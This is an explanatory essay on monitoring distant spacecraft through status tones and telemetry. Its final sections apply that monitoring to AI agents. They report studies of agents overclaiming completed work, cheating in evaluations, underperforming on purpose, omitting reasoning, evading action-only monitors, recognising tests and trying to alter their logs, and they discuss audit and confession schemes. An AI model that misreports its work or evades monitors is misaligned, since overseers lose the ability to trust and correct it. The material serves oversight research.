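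Full contacts do little about faults that cause damage quickly. If a fault destroys the vehicle in three days, a contact every nine weeks has a one-in-21 chance of falling within that time. Weekly telemetry would have a 43% chance, and the Lewis satellite was lost in less than a night. The craft has to rely on its own sensors, rules and automatic responses for fast faults, so engineers should write rules for these first and leave slowly developing faults to the full contacts. The tone still helps with faults in between, which the rules detect and which leave ground controllers a week or more to act.

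Neither kind of check is reliable while a new craft's behaviour is still unfamiliar. The Lewis board considered it a serious error to leave a newly launched satellite unattended in a low, unstable orbit. The ground crew had seen three unexplained problems in three days and could have declared an emergency, which would have brought in more stations and staff.

### Losing the feel for normal behaviour

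Full contact works only if the engineers reading the data can recognise something odd. Venus Express engineers could do this because they regularly checked data from the reaction wheels. With contact every nine weeks, an engineer would see new data about six times a year.

The Lewis operators knew their craft poorly and could not play back its onboard recorder, which held data that might have explained the first fault. The test team had often met a similar problem in the factory and had a way round it. The board thought the operators' inexperience with the recorder might be one reason they could not play it back. TRW had moved most of the development work from Virginia to California and left the ground crew in Virginia. It had also planned no training simulator, because it had expected the builders and operators to work side by side.

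The board called the project's reliance on safe mode "a false sense of security". Managers believed the craft could stay safe unattended for 72 hours, so they put less effort into reviews, training and emergency planning. A long run of green tones could have a similar effect, even on a team that began with good habits.

To stay familiar with its craft, the New Horizons team kept part-time controllers on the mission and had operators take part in software tests, where they saw how the software behaved when something was wrong. The team also held rehearsals of about a week, using simulated data on the real workstations.

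According to Bowman's account, controllers lost contact with the craft at 1:54 p.m. on 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby. They regained contact 77 minutes later and found the craft in safe mode. They had an approved recovery plan by 10:30 that night, and the craft was ready for the flyby commands by 9:30 a.m. on 6 July, less than 44 hours after the fault. The team had estimated that recovering from a fault it had never seen before would take four days.

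This recovery was impressive, but it does not show how months of quiet affect operators, because New Horizons had been awake for seven months by then and the team was receiving data every day as the spacecraft approached Pluto. A better test would be to give operators a recording with a hidden fault at the end of a long hibernation, and compare how quickly they find it with how quickly they find one after months of regular telemetry.

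Operators of a beacon mission also have to learn to read summaries of the data. DeCoste and colleagues found that Deep Space 1's staff were not used to them, and advised later missions to use summaries during testing before launch. Engineers could then learn what a fault looks like in a summary while they still have the full readings to compare it with.

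## When the part that judges or reports is itself at fault

Even good rules can mislead ground controllers when the fault is in the computer that applies them, the stored values they depend on, or the path that carries the result to Earth. NASA has had a case of each, respectively on New Horizons in 2015, Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and Voyager 1 in 2022.

### New Horizons swaps computers

New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015 while its main computer was compressing recorded data to free up space and writing the nine days of flyby commands to its permanent memory. Bowman explains that the processor could not keep up with both tasks at once.

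The fault-protection rules run on the main computer, so they can't be the only check on it. According to Hersman and colleagues, if the computer stops communicating with the power system, all the critical backup units switch on and the craft reconfigures itself. The computer regularly sends a signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is working. A missing heartbeat, like a missing weekly status tone, is ambiguous, because the computer may have failed or may only be too busy to send it. New Horizons' software treated a missing heartbeat as a failure and put the backup computer in charge, and the craft went into safe mode.

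Signals from New Horizons took nearly four and a half hours to reach Earth, so by the time controllers lost contact, the craft had already been transmitting from its backup computer for about three hours. The team first checked that the ground station was not to blame. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports the explanation that project manager Glen Fountain gave two days later. The team knew that the craft would need about an hour to start transmitting from its backup computer, and they found that signal when they expected to. The timing therefore pointed to a computer swap before anyone had read any data.

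Engineers then used telemetry to find the cause. On 5 July they reported that the former main computer was healthy, and the team made it the main computer again for the flyby, partly because it had a longer record of working well. Because of the false diagnosis, the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, most of them because the team chose to concentrate on recovery. Part of one set of recorded data was also permanently lost. The craft's diagnosis was wrong, but its response was safe because it left a working computer in contact with Earth.

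### Mars Global Surveyor and the hot battery

Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter launched in 1996, was probably destroyed by its own response to a false diagnosis. NASA never regained contact, so the review board had to reconstruct the events, which NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) gives as the likely cause.

The craft had two redundant control systems, and each stored the angle that would point the main antenna at Earth in an emergency. The trouble began in September 2005, when operators updated the two copies at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team noticed it in a later readout of the memory and decided to remove it. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses, which corrupted the emergency antenna angle and disabled the limits on how far the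 solar panels could turn.

Neither error had any visible effect for five months. Then, on 2 November, a routine command to move the solar panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection classified the panel's joint as stuck, switched to a backup controller and put the craft into its version of safe mode. During a 13-minute contact that day, operators received a string of alarms, but the telemetry showed the panel turning freely on the backup controller and no sign of immediate danger.

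In safe mode, the craft's new orientation exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated. Overcharging also heats a battery, so the power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it early on every orbit. The other battery could not run the craft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the safety response did not include a check that the new orientation was thermally safe.

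Telemetry from those hours would have shown a hot battery losing charge, but the corrupted angle had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Stations received no signal at the next contact, two hours later. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, by which time the batteries were probably dead.

Within a week, the team discovered that other Deep Space Network equipment, recording for a science experiment, had picked up the craft's signal hours after the fault. The signal was too weak for the main receivers. A detector built for faint signals might have found it in time, which would have shown that the transmitter was working and that the antenna was probably pointing the wrong way. Even so, the team might not have saved the craft, because it did not respond to any of their commands.

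### Voyager 1's meaningless data

Voyager 1's fault in 2022 affected only the reports. That May, data from the attitude control system, which keeps the craft's antenna pointed at Earth, stopped making sense. Some values looked random, and others did not match any state the system could be in. No fault protection had triggered, and the craft was still carrying out commands and returning science data.

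The best evidence that Voyager 1's attitude control system was working was the spacecraft's radio signal, which had not weakened, according to JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (2022). The main dish is 3.7 metres across and sends out a beam so narrow that, at 8.4 gigahertz, a pointing error of about a third of a degree would halve the signal received on Earth. The steady signal therefore meant that the antenna was pointing almost exactly at Earth, whatever the attitude data showed.

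By August, according to JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* (2022), engineers had found that the attitude control system had started sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years before and was corrupting the data. They fixed the problem by commanding the system to use the right computer. They did not yet know why it had switched, but suspected a faulty command from another onboard computer.

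Voyager 1's onboard software correctly determined that the craft was pointing the right way, but it had no rule for recognising the fault in the reporting path. On a beacon mission, the same fault could have produced a false all-clear, with the vehicle reporting "all is well" when it was not.

The corruption would also have been harder to detect from tones. Engineers noticed Voyager 1's problem because most random values are impossible, but every tone in a set of four is a valid message. If a fault made the craft choose its tone at random, one tone in four would mean "all is well".

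### What a station can measure for itself

A ground station can also learn about a craft from the physical properties of its radio signal, which do not depend on the onboard software's conclusions. Even a status tone provides this evidence, because the midpoint between its two strong lines is the carrier frequency.

| What the station measures | What it can show | What else could cause the same change |
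|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Where the antenna is pointing | A weaker transmitter; bad weather or a fault at the station |
| Frequency | Speed towards or away from Earth; spin | A change in the craft's oscillator |
| Rate of frequency drift | Changes in the oscillator's temperature | Acceleration |
| Time at which the signal changes | Whether the clock and stored commands are running correctly | An error in the craft's estimated distance |

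A vehicle's motion towards or away from the listener changes the frequency of its received signal, an effect called the Doppler shift. At 8.4 gigahertz, a change in speed of 1 metre a second shifts the frequency by 28 hertz, so a detector with one-hertz steps, like Deep Space 1's, could pick up a change of about 4 centimetres a second. New Horizons weighs about 400 kilograms, and burning roughly 7 grams of hydrazine in a thruster aligned with Earth would change its speed by that much. A station could notice an unplanned firing of that size even if no onboard rule had detected it.

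Spin can make the frequency swing back and forth. An antenna a metre from the axis of a craft turning five times a minute moves at about half a metre a second, so a station viewing the craft from the side would see the frequency rise and fall by up to 15 hertz every 12 seconds. In principle, a close look at the frequency could have revealed the spin that Lewis's gyroscope did not sense. The method works poorly when the axis points at Earth, as it does on New Horizons, because the antenna then moves sideways relative to the station.

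The oscillator's temperature affects the frequency of the spacecraft's radio signal. Deep Space 1's engineers had a table linking the two, according to DeCoste and colleagues, and engineers on Earth could use such a table to estimate the temperature from the frequency they received. The craft's 76 monitored measurements appear to include an oscillator temperature, so engineers could have checked that sensor's readings against this estimate. New Horizons' oscillator is oven-controlled, which rules out this check but allows a much better measurement of speed.

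A single frequency reading cannot distinguish the effect of speed from that of temperature, but the size of a change in frequency often can. Motion alone could have caused the frequency drift that followed Deep Space 1's photography turns only if the craft had accelerated at about 0.2 metres per second squared, roughly a thousand times what its ion engine could produce.

A more reliable way to separate them is to lock the craft's transmitter to a steady signal from Earth, which removes the craft's own oscillator from the measurement. On 19 April 1999, when a ground signal set Deep Space 1's frequency, the recorded error was zero instead of the usual several kilohertz. This method takes more antenna time than listening for a tone, because a station has to transmit to the craft first.

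### An 18-second error in Deep Space 1's time

Deep Space 1's tones exposed an error that the onboard software was not checking for. The craft carried out stored commands when its clock reached set readings, and engineers used a formula to convert those readings into ordinary time. The team could use the command schedule and the craft's distance to calculate when each change in a series of tones should arrive.

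According to the log for 6 January 1999, the changes arrived about 20 seconds off schedule. The flight team later traced the discrepancy to an error of 18 to 19 seconds in the conversion between the craft's clock and ordinary time. An error in the estimated distance could not have explained it, because light travels more than 5 million kilometres in 18 seconds and navigators knew the craft's position far more precisely than that.

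The onboard clock readings would probably have looked normal, since each command would have run at its specified reading. The error showed up only when someone compared the craft's actions with a clock on Earth. An 18-second error was large enough to matter, because it corresponds to about 270 kilometres at about 15 kilometres a second, the speed at which Deep Space 1 passed its target asteroid that July.

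The log for 18 March shows a discrepancy of only 10 seconds, and DeCoste and colleagues do not say whether engineers had partly corrected the error by then.

### Commands with an effect visible from Earth

Operators can also command a craft to do something that changes its signal predictably, as Rosetta's controllers did when they had it switch its telemetry on and off before hibernation. In a more demanding case in January 2000, Deep Space 1's team used the strength of the craft's signal to time a command that stopped its turn. According to SpaceRef, they sent a code that triggered commands already stored on board.

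The craft could not stop at once, so the stored commands also made it turn back after overshooting. According to a mission log (JPL, 2000), the team saw the signal grow, begin to fade and then grow again. Before any telemetry arrived, this pattern confirmed that the craft had received the code and carried out both movements. A problem at the ground station could have weakened the signal, but would have been very unlikely to produce the whole sequence at the expected times.

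A beacon mission could use a similar test on the software that chooses the status. A tone stuck on "all is well" looks the same as one from a healthy craft, however long it lasts. Suppose a battery is at 24 °C and its upper limit is 28 °C. Operators could command the craft to lower the limit to 20 °C for a few hours, then restore it and reset the tone. If the software works, the tone should change soon after the command takes effect. At New Horizons' present distance, a command sent at 8:00 on Monday morning would arrive at 16:52, and the changed tone would reach Earth shortly after 1:44 on Tuesday.

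This test checks the command receiver, the limit software, the table of ratings and the transmitter, but not the sensor, because a sensor stuck at 24 °C would pass. To check the sensor too, operators could set the limit just above the current reading and switch on a heater. The tone should then change only if the sensor registers the warming.

Before a long hibernation, operators could load such a test for a date several months ahead, when the ground would expect a warning tone and treat a green one as a sign of trouble. They would also need to see the tone return to green afterwards, in case a real fault occurred during the test. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began with an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy, so tests should use ordinary commands with built-in checks, avoid writing directly to memory, and end automatically.

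### One set of rules or two

The Deep Space 1 team recommended that fault protection and the status tone use the same rules, which keeps the craft's response consistent with its status and saved data. But if a shared rule wrongly classifies a battery as healthy, the craft does nothing and the tone stays green.

Elaborate rules are also hard to check. Cancro (*APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2010) traces how the Applied Physics Laboratory's rule systems grew more complex. CONTOUR, a comet probe launched in 2002, had 259 rules with an average of 2.4 inputs each. MESSENGER, a Mercury probe launched two years later, had 208 rules with an average of 10.2 inputs each. New Horizons has the same type of system. Because rules can switch one another off, one mistake can disable several checks.

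Testing such systems takes a lot of work. Staff spent about 14 hours on each of 66 requirements for STEREO, a pair of Sun-watching probes. Software could check up to one requirement a second on a model of the system, but Cancro warns that this does not replace tests on the real hardware.

A second set of simple limit checks would be easier to test than the main fault-protection rules and could catch some faults they miss, but it would also raise false alarms. In an invented example, the chance of a real fault is 2% each week. Fault protection detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of weeks, while the separate checks detect 70% of faults and raise a false alarm in 5% of weeks. Either system can turn the tone red, and each false alarm leads to an eight-hour telemetry pass. Engineers schedule full contacts often enough to keep the chance of an unreported fault below 2%.

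| Rules that can set the tone | Share of faults detected | Weeks between full contacts | Antenna hours for full contacts in 46 weeks | Antenna hours for false alarms in 46 weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault protection only | 90% | 9 | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Both, with independent misses | 97% | 33 | 8 | 25 | 33 |
| Both, with related misses | 93.5% | 15 | 24 | 25 | 49 |

In the second row, the separate checks detect 70% of the faults that fault protection misses, the same share as for faults in general. In the third row, they detect only half as many of the missed faults. In that case the extra rules save no antenna time, although the passes prompted by false alarms would still give engineers more looks at the data.

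The third row is probably closer to what a real mission would get, because both sets of rules often use the same sensors and reflect the same engineers' ideas about what can go wrong. Deep Space 1's signed-number error would have affected any check that used the converted readings, even one with separate rules. Separate rules would not have helped with Voyager 1's garbled data either, because the corruption happened after the data had left the attitude control system. Separate rules are useful only if the sensors, the computer and the route to Earth are also separate.

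Separate systems also need to stay consistent with each other. Mars Global Surveyor stored two copies of the antenna angle as a safeguard, but operators made the error that led to the spacecraft's loss while trying to make the copies match.

A mission that adds separate checks can limit the harm from their mistakes by letting them change the tone but not control the craft. A false alarm would then use up an antenna pass but would not interrupt the craft's work the way the computer swap did on New Horizons. A craft with as many tone settings as New Horizons could also reserve one for a fault that only the separate checks have found. Engineers receiving that tone would know to compare the sensor readings with the signal itself before deciding whether the checks or fault protection was right.

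## Reports from a system that has reasons to hide something

None of the spacecraft described so far had anything to gain from a wrong report. New Horizons' software wrongly treated a busy computer as a failed one, and a computer on Voyager 1 scrambled the data passing through it, but neither error depended on whether anyone on the ground was checking. Software that pursues a goal can gain from a wrong report. Suppose engineers train a future probe's software to collect as many observations as possible, and every red beacon stops observations for a day while the ground investigates. Training could then favour software that reports "all is well" despite a problem whenever the ground is unlikely to find out.

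Software has a motive, for an overseer's purposes, if what it reports depends on what the report will bring about. Its errors favour the outcome it is seeking and become rarer when a check is likely, whereas a faulty system makes errors in both directions, false alarms as well as false all-clears, and its error rate is the same whether or not anyone is checking.

If the reporter adapts to the checks, the share of faults that the rules miss depends on how often engineers look. This undermines the arithmetic for green weeks, which assumed a constant share, and it means a mission can't measure the share once and reuse it.

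### Choosing which reports to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies this problem with a company that knows how much its project earned and a lender that can find out only through a costly audit. If the repayment varied with reported earnings and nobody audited, the company would always report whichever figure led to the smallest repayment. So all unaudited reports must lead to the same repayment, and the company can pay less only if it submits to an audit.

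Townsend proves, under certain assumptions about risk and audit costs, that the best contract of this kind audits only earnings below some level. An ordinary loan works this way. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender pays for an audit only if the borrower defaults. Insurance with a deductible follows the same logic, since the insurer investigates only customers who file claims.

Audits should target the reports that a dishonest party would want to send. A profitable company would like to claim it is poor, so a lender audits companies that report being poor. A vehicle that gains from being left alone would send a green tone, so its operators should audit green tones. Beacon monitoring does the reverse, because a red tone leads to full contact and a green one leads to no follow-up. That is sensible for an honest vehicle, since engineers need data to repair a fault. They would still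 need the data from a vehicle with a motive to deceive, but they could believe its red tone before seeing the data, because calling for help takes away from its observing time.

However, which reports to check depends on the motive for misreporting. Under the proposal by Sanchez Net and colleagues, a spacecraft's request would get it an antenna sooner. A project team that wanted more contact could rate minor events as "urgent", so the red tones would be the ones to audit.

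### Unannounced checks of green reports

Auditing every green report would cost as much as weekly telemetry. Townsend shows that random audits can be cheaper. The company reports first, and then a random draw with odds known to both sides determines whether it is audited. In Townsend's example, this beats the best contract with fixed audits, because a high enough chance of an audit keeps the company honest. Bank inspections and American tax audits are also partly random.

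The probe that loses a day of observing for each red beacon can serve as an example. Let L be the number of observing days it loses if a check finds a fault it has hidden, and q the chance of a check in any green week. Reporting the fault costs one day. Hiding it costs q × L days on average, so honesty pays when:

q × L ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1/L

The table applies this to a 46-week hibernation, with eight hours of antenna time for each check.

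| Days lost if a check finds a hidden fault | Share of green weeks to check | Average antenna hours in 46 weeks | Chance of no check in 46 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as reporting it) | 100% | 368 | None |
| 2 | 50% | 184 | Almost none |
| 10 | 10% | 37 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 4 | 63% |

A harsher penalty allows rarer checks. Townsend notes that if the penalty could be made harsher without limit, audits could become almost, though never entirely, unnecessary. This relies on the reporter responding to the penalty. If the probe's software had never been trained on that penalty, checking 1% of weeks would leave a 63% chance of missing a fault hidden for the whole hibernation. A mission that doubts that its penalty will work should choose the check frequency from the last column.

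Harsh penalties also punish honest mistakes. If a vehicle's rules catch 90% of faults and the weekly fault risk is 2%, then after 46 green weeks about one honest vehicle in 11 would have a fault its rules had missed, and a check might not distinguish that from concealment. Operators would lose the observing days too, so they might not carry out the threat.

Checks that sometimes miss a fault have to be more frequent. If each check finds only half the hidden faults, the required share doubles, from 10% to 20% for a ten-day penalty. With a penalty of less than two days, even weekly checks would not be enough.

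At a ten-day penalty, random checks take about as much antenna time as the full contacts made every nine weeks to guard against missed faults. A system with a reason to hide a fault could defeat the fixed schedule by hiding it for eight weeks and reporting it in the ninth. With purely random dates, about 39% of nine-week periods would contain no check. A mission could decide at random each week whether to check, and also make contact whenever nine weeks had passed without a check.

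Surprise checks are also hard to arrange with a distant craft. When New Horizons hibernates, its computer already holds the schedule of any planned telemetry sessions. An unannounced check would need a new command, sent after the green tone had arrived. The command should request readings that were recorded before it reached the craft and kept in storage that the reporting software can't alter.

### Why differing interests make messages coarse

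Operators who lack the resources for checks can learn only a limited amount by asking for a more detailed report if the reporter's interests differ from theirs. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed why in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

In the standard example, the reporter knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, that number is a vehicle's health, from 0 for failing to 1 for perfect. Operators decide how much freedom to give the vehicle, also from 0 to 1, and want it to match the vehicle's health. The vehicle's software aims for 0.05 more freedom than that. It can send any message without penalty, and nobody checks whether the message is true.

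Exact reports can't be trusted here. If operators believed them, a vehicle at 0.40 would report 0.45. Operators would learn to subtract 0.05, the vehicle would add more, and the figures would become meaningless. Crawford and Sobel prove that any remaining communication indicates only which interval the number lies in.

A vehicle on the boundary between two intervals must do equally well with either message, or vehicles near the boundary would switch. In this example, that condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three intervals that add up to 1 then have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals would need lengths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so three messages is the maximum.

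The cut at 0.133 shows how the condition works. A vehicle there aims for a freedom of 0.183. Operators respond to each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is 0.067 for the lowest message and 0.300 for the middle one. Both are 0.117 from the vehicle's target, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

The top message, equivalent to "all is well", covers states from 0.47 to 1, more than half of the possible range. Bad news is more specific because a vehicle that wants more freedom has little reason to exaggerate its faults. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven messages, but with a bias of 0.25 or more, operators would learn nothing from any message.

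Deep Space 1's designers, by contrast, chose to make its four messages coarse. With more tones, an honest vehicle would convey more, but a vehicle with a bias of 0.05 would still convey only three messages' worth. The result assumes that operators know the size of the bias and can't check the reports, so audits can give operators information that a longer list of messages can't.

### How often AI agents' reports match their work

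An AI agent is a language model that carries out a job in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. It usually ends with a report to the person who assigned the job, who may read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 of these reports with logs of the work. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. On average, the reports mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is unavoidable, as it was in Deep Space 1's summary telemetry, so a report should be judged by whether the claims it includes give a true picture.

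*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often claimed to have done more than they had. The researchers gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read them all, and nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to mislead. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the record of the agent's actions. A second model then compared each agent's report with this count.

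The agent left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews. It disclosed this in only 152 of its reports on those reviews, falsely claimed a complete review in 409, and didn't mention the gap in 213, so 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

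A report that mentioned no gap was therefore poor evidence of a complete review. If all 366 complete reviews were reported as complete, 988 reports mentioned no gap, and 622 of them (63%) followed incomplete reviews. Reading such a report would have lowered a user's estimate of the chance of unread files by only five points, from 68% to 63%.

Models misreported in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 reviews, admitted it in 25 and falsely claimed to have read everything in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made only eight such claims in 82 incomplete reviews, but in 54 of the others its report didn't mention the unread files. A checker that looked only for false statements would catch most of the Claude cases and miss most of the Grok ones.

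The test cannot show whether the agents had a motive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition, and they put every complete review into one category whatever its report said. An agent that read everything but reported a gap would not be counted as making an error, so the results can't show whether agents overstate their reviews more often than they understate them.

Reports from ordinary work were more accurate, though still often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and agents. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. This suggests a bias towards good news, but the sample may exaggerate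 it, because users are more likely to notice and challenge a false claim of success than a false claim of failure.

In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent added code to repair a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit it reported, but its claim about the effect was wrong. Correcting such claims took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

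Asking the agent directly is not a reliable check either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating, meaning actions outside the rules of the task, in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested cheated at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their answers would be mistakes rather than attempts to hide something.

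General questions about a model's habits produce even less reliable answers. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually behave and compared the answers with what they did on everyday tasks. When asked how they present their own corrections, the models chose "explicit admission" 96% of the time, but they explicitly admitted corrections in only 23% of observed cases. Their answers seem to describe how a good assistant ought to behave.

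### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove a model's reason for hiding things. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubtful judgements. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in it affects the score of the main answer. A model that cheats and then confesses honestly therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for the confession.

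The equivalent for the probe would be losing no observing time when it sends a red beacon. It would then gain nothing by hiding a fault, and operators would need fewer audits to keep its reports honest.

A model could also learn to fool the scorer of its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting is usually easier than lying convincingly. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick gets more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its scorer half the time. But a model that used a trick can easily show how it worked, and if the scorer accepts such admissions more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average than a false one.

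OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting words. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence whether or not it was true. As training continued, the answers fooled the scorer more often. The confessions became more accurate, although the same weak scorer judged them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

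Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. The figure appears to be a share of all responses, not just those that broke an instruction. If so, the model failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, for example over an ambiguous instruction, so they look more like faults than concealment.

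As in beacon monitoring, reports are harder to check when they indicate no problem. The scorer can easily check an admission because the model points to the evidence, but has to search the whole answer to disprove a denial. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what the form asks about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In one test of whether models underperform on purpose, confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well, so an overseer would not have learned that the errors were deliberate.

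### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read that as well. The supervised system still writes it, but does so to complete the task, so it may contain things the final report leaves out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read the reasoning caught more than those that saw only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

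This source of evidence is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they were more likely than earlier models to get past monitors that saw only their actions.

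AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The tests of omission show that models can leave things out when instructed to, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. But as models become able to do longer tasks without written reasoning, overseers will more often have no reasoning to read, even if the models have no motive to hide anything.

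### Where the comparison with spacecraft fails

The comparison holds for the basic arrangement, since both the craft and the agent select what to report, and the best check on either is a record that the reporter didn't write. For a spacecraft, that record is the strength and frequency of the signal itself. For an agent, it is the log of commands kept by the software that runs it, which Smyth et al. and Yang et al. both used. 凤凰网 mentions that OpenAI has seen agents try to alter their own records, so the log has to be out of the agent's reach.

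Oversight of AI agents is limited by the time people have to read the log, not by distance or weak signals. The complete log is available at once and costs almost nothing to store. Other models can do much of the reading, a practice that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical. Yang and colleagues built a model-based checker that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed and false detections, about 13 points higher than the same model given a simple instruction to look for unfaithful claims.

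Overseers can also repeat an agent's task to measure its error rate. Smyth and colleagues ran each job 20 times per model and counted the misreports. A beacon mission depends instead on guesses about coverage. New Horizons, for example, has gone through its 46-week hibernation only once.

Tests of an agent can be less informative than tests of a spacecraft, though, because the agent may recognise them. If operators lowered a battery's alarm limit to see whether the tone changed, the spacecraft's rules would respond exactly as they would to a real fault. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured error rate will be too low. Auditors can avoid this by checking real jobs after the agent has delivered its report, because nothing during a job shows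 whether it will be audited.

The number of audits needed depends on how rare misreports are. If 37% of reports contain a false claim, five random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the same chance takes about 230 audits. Suppose a model checks every report instead, catching 95% of misreports and wrongly flagging 5% of honest reports. Out of 1,000 reports with ten misreports, it would flag about 59, of which nine or ten would be actual misreports. A person would have to check all 59 against their logs to find them, which is still far less work than checking 1,000.
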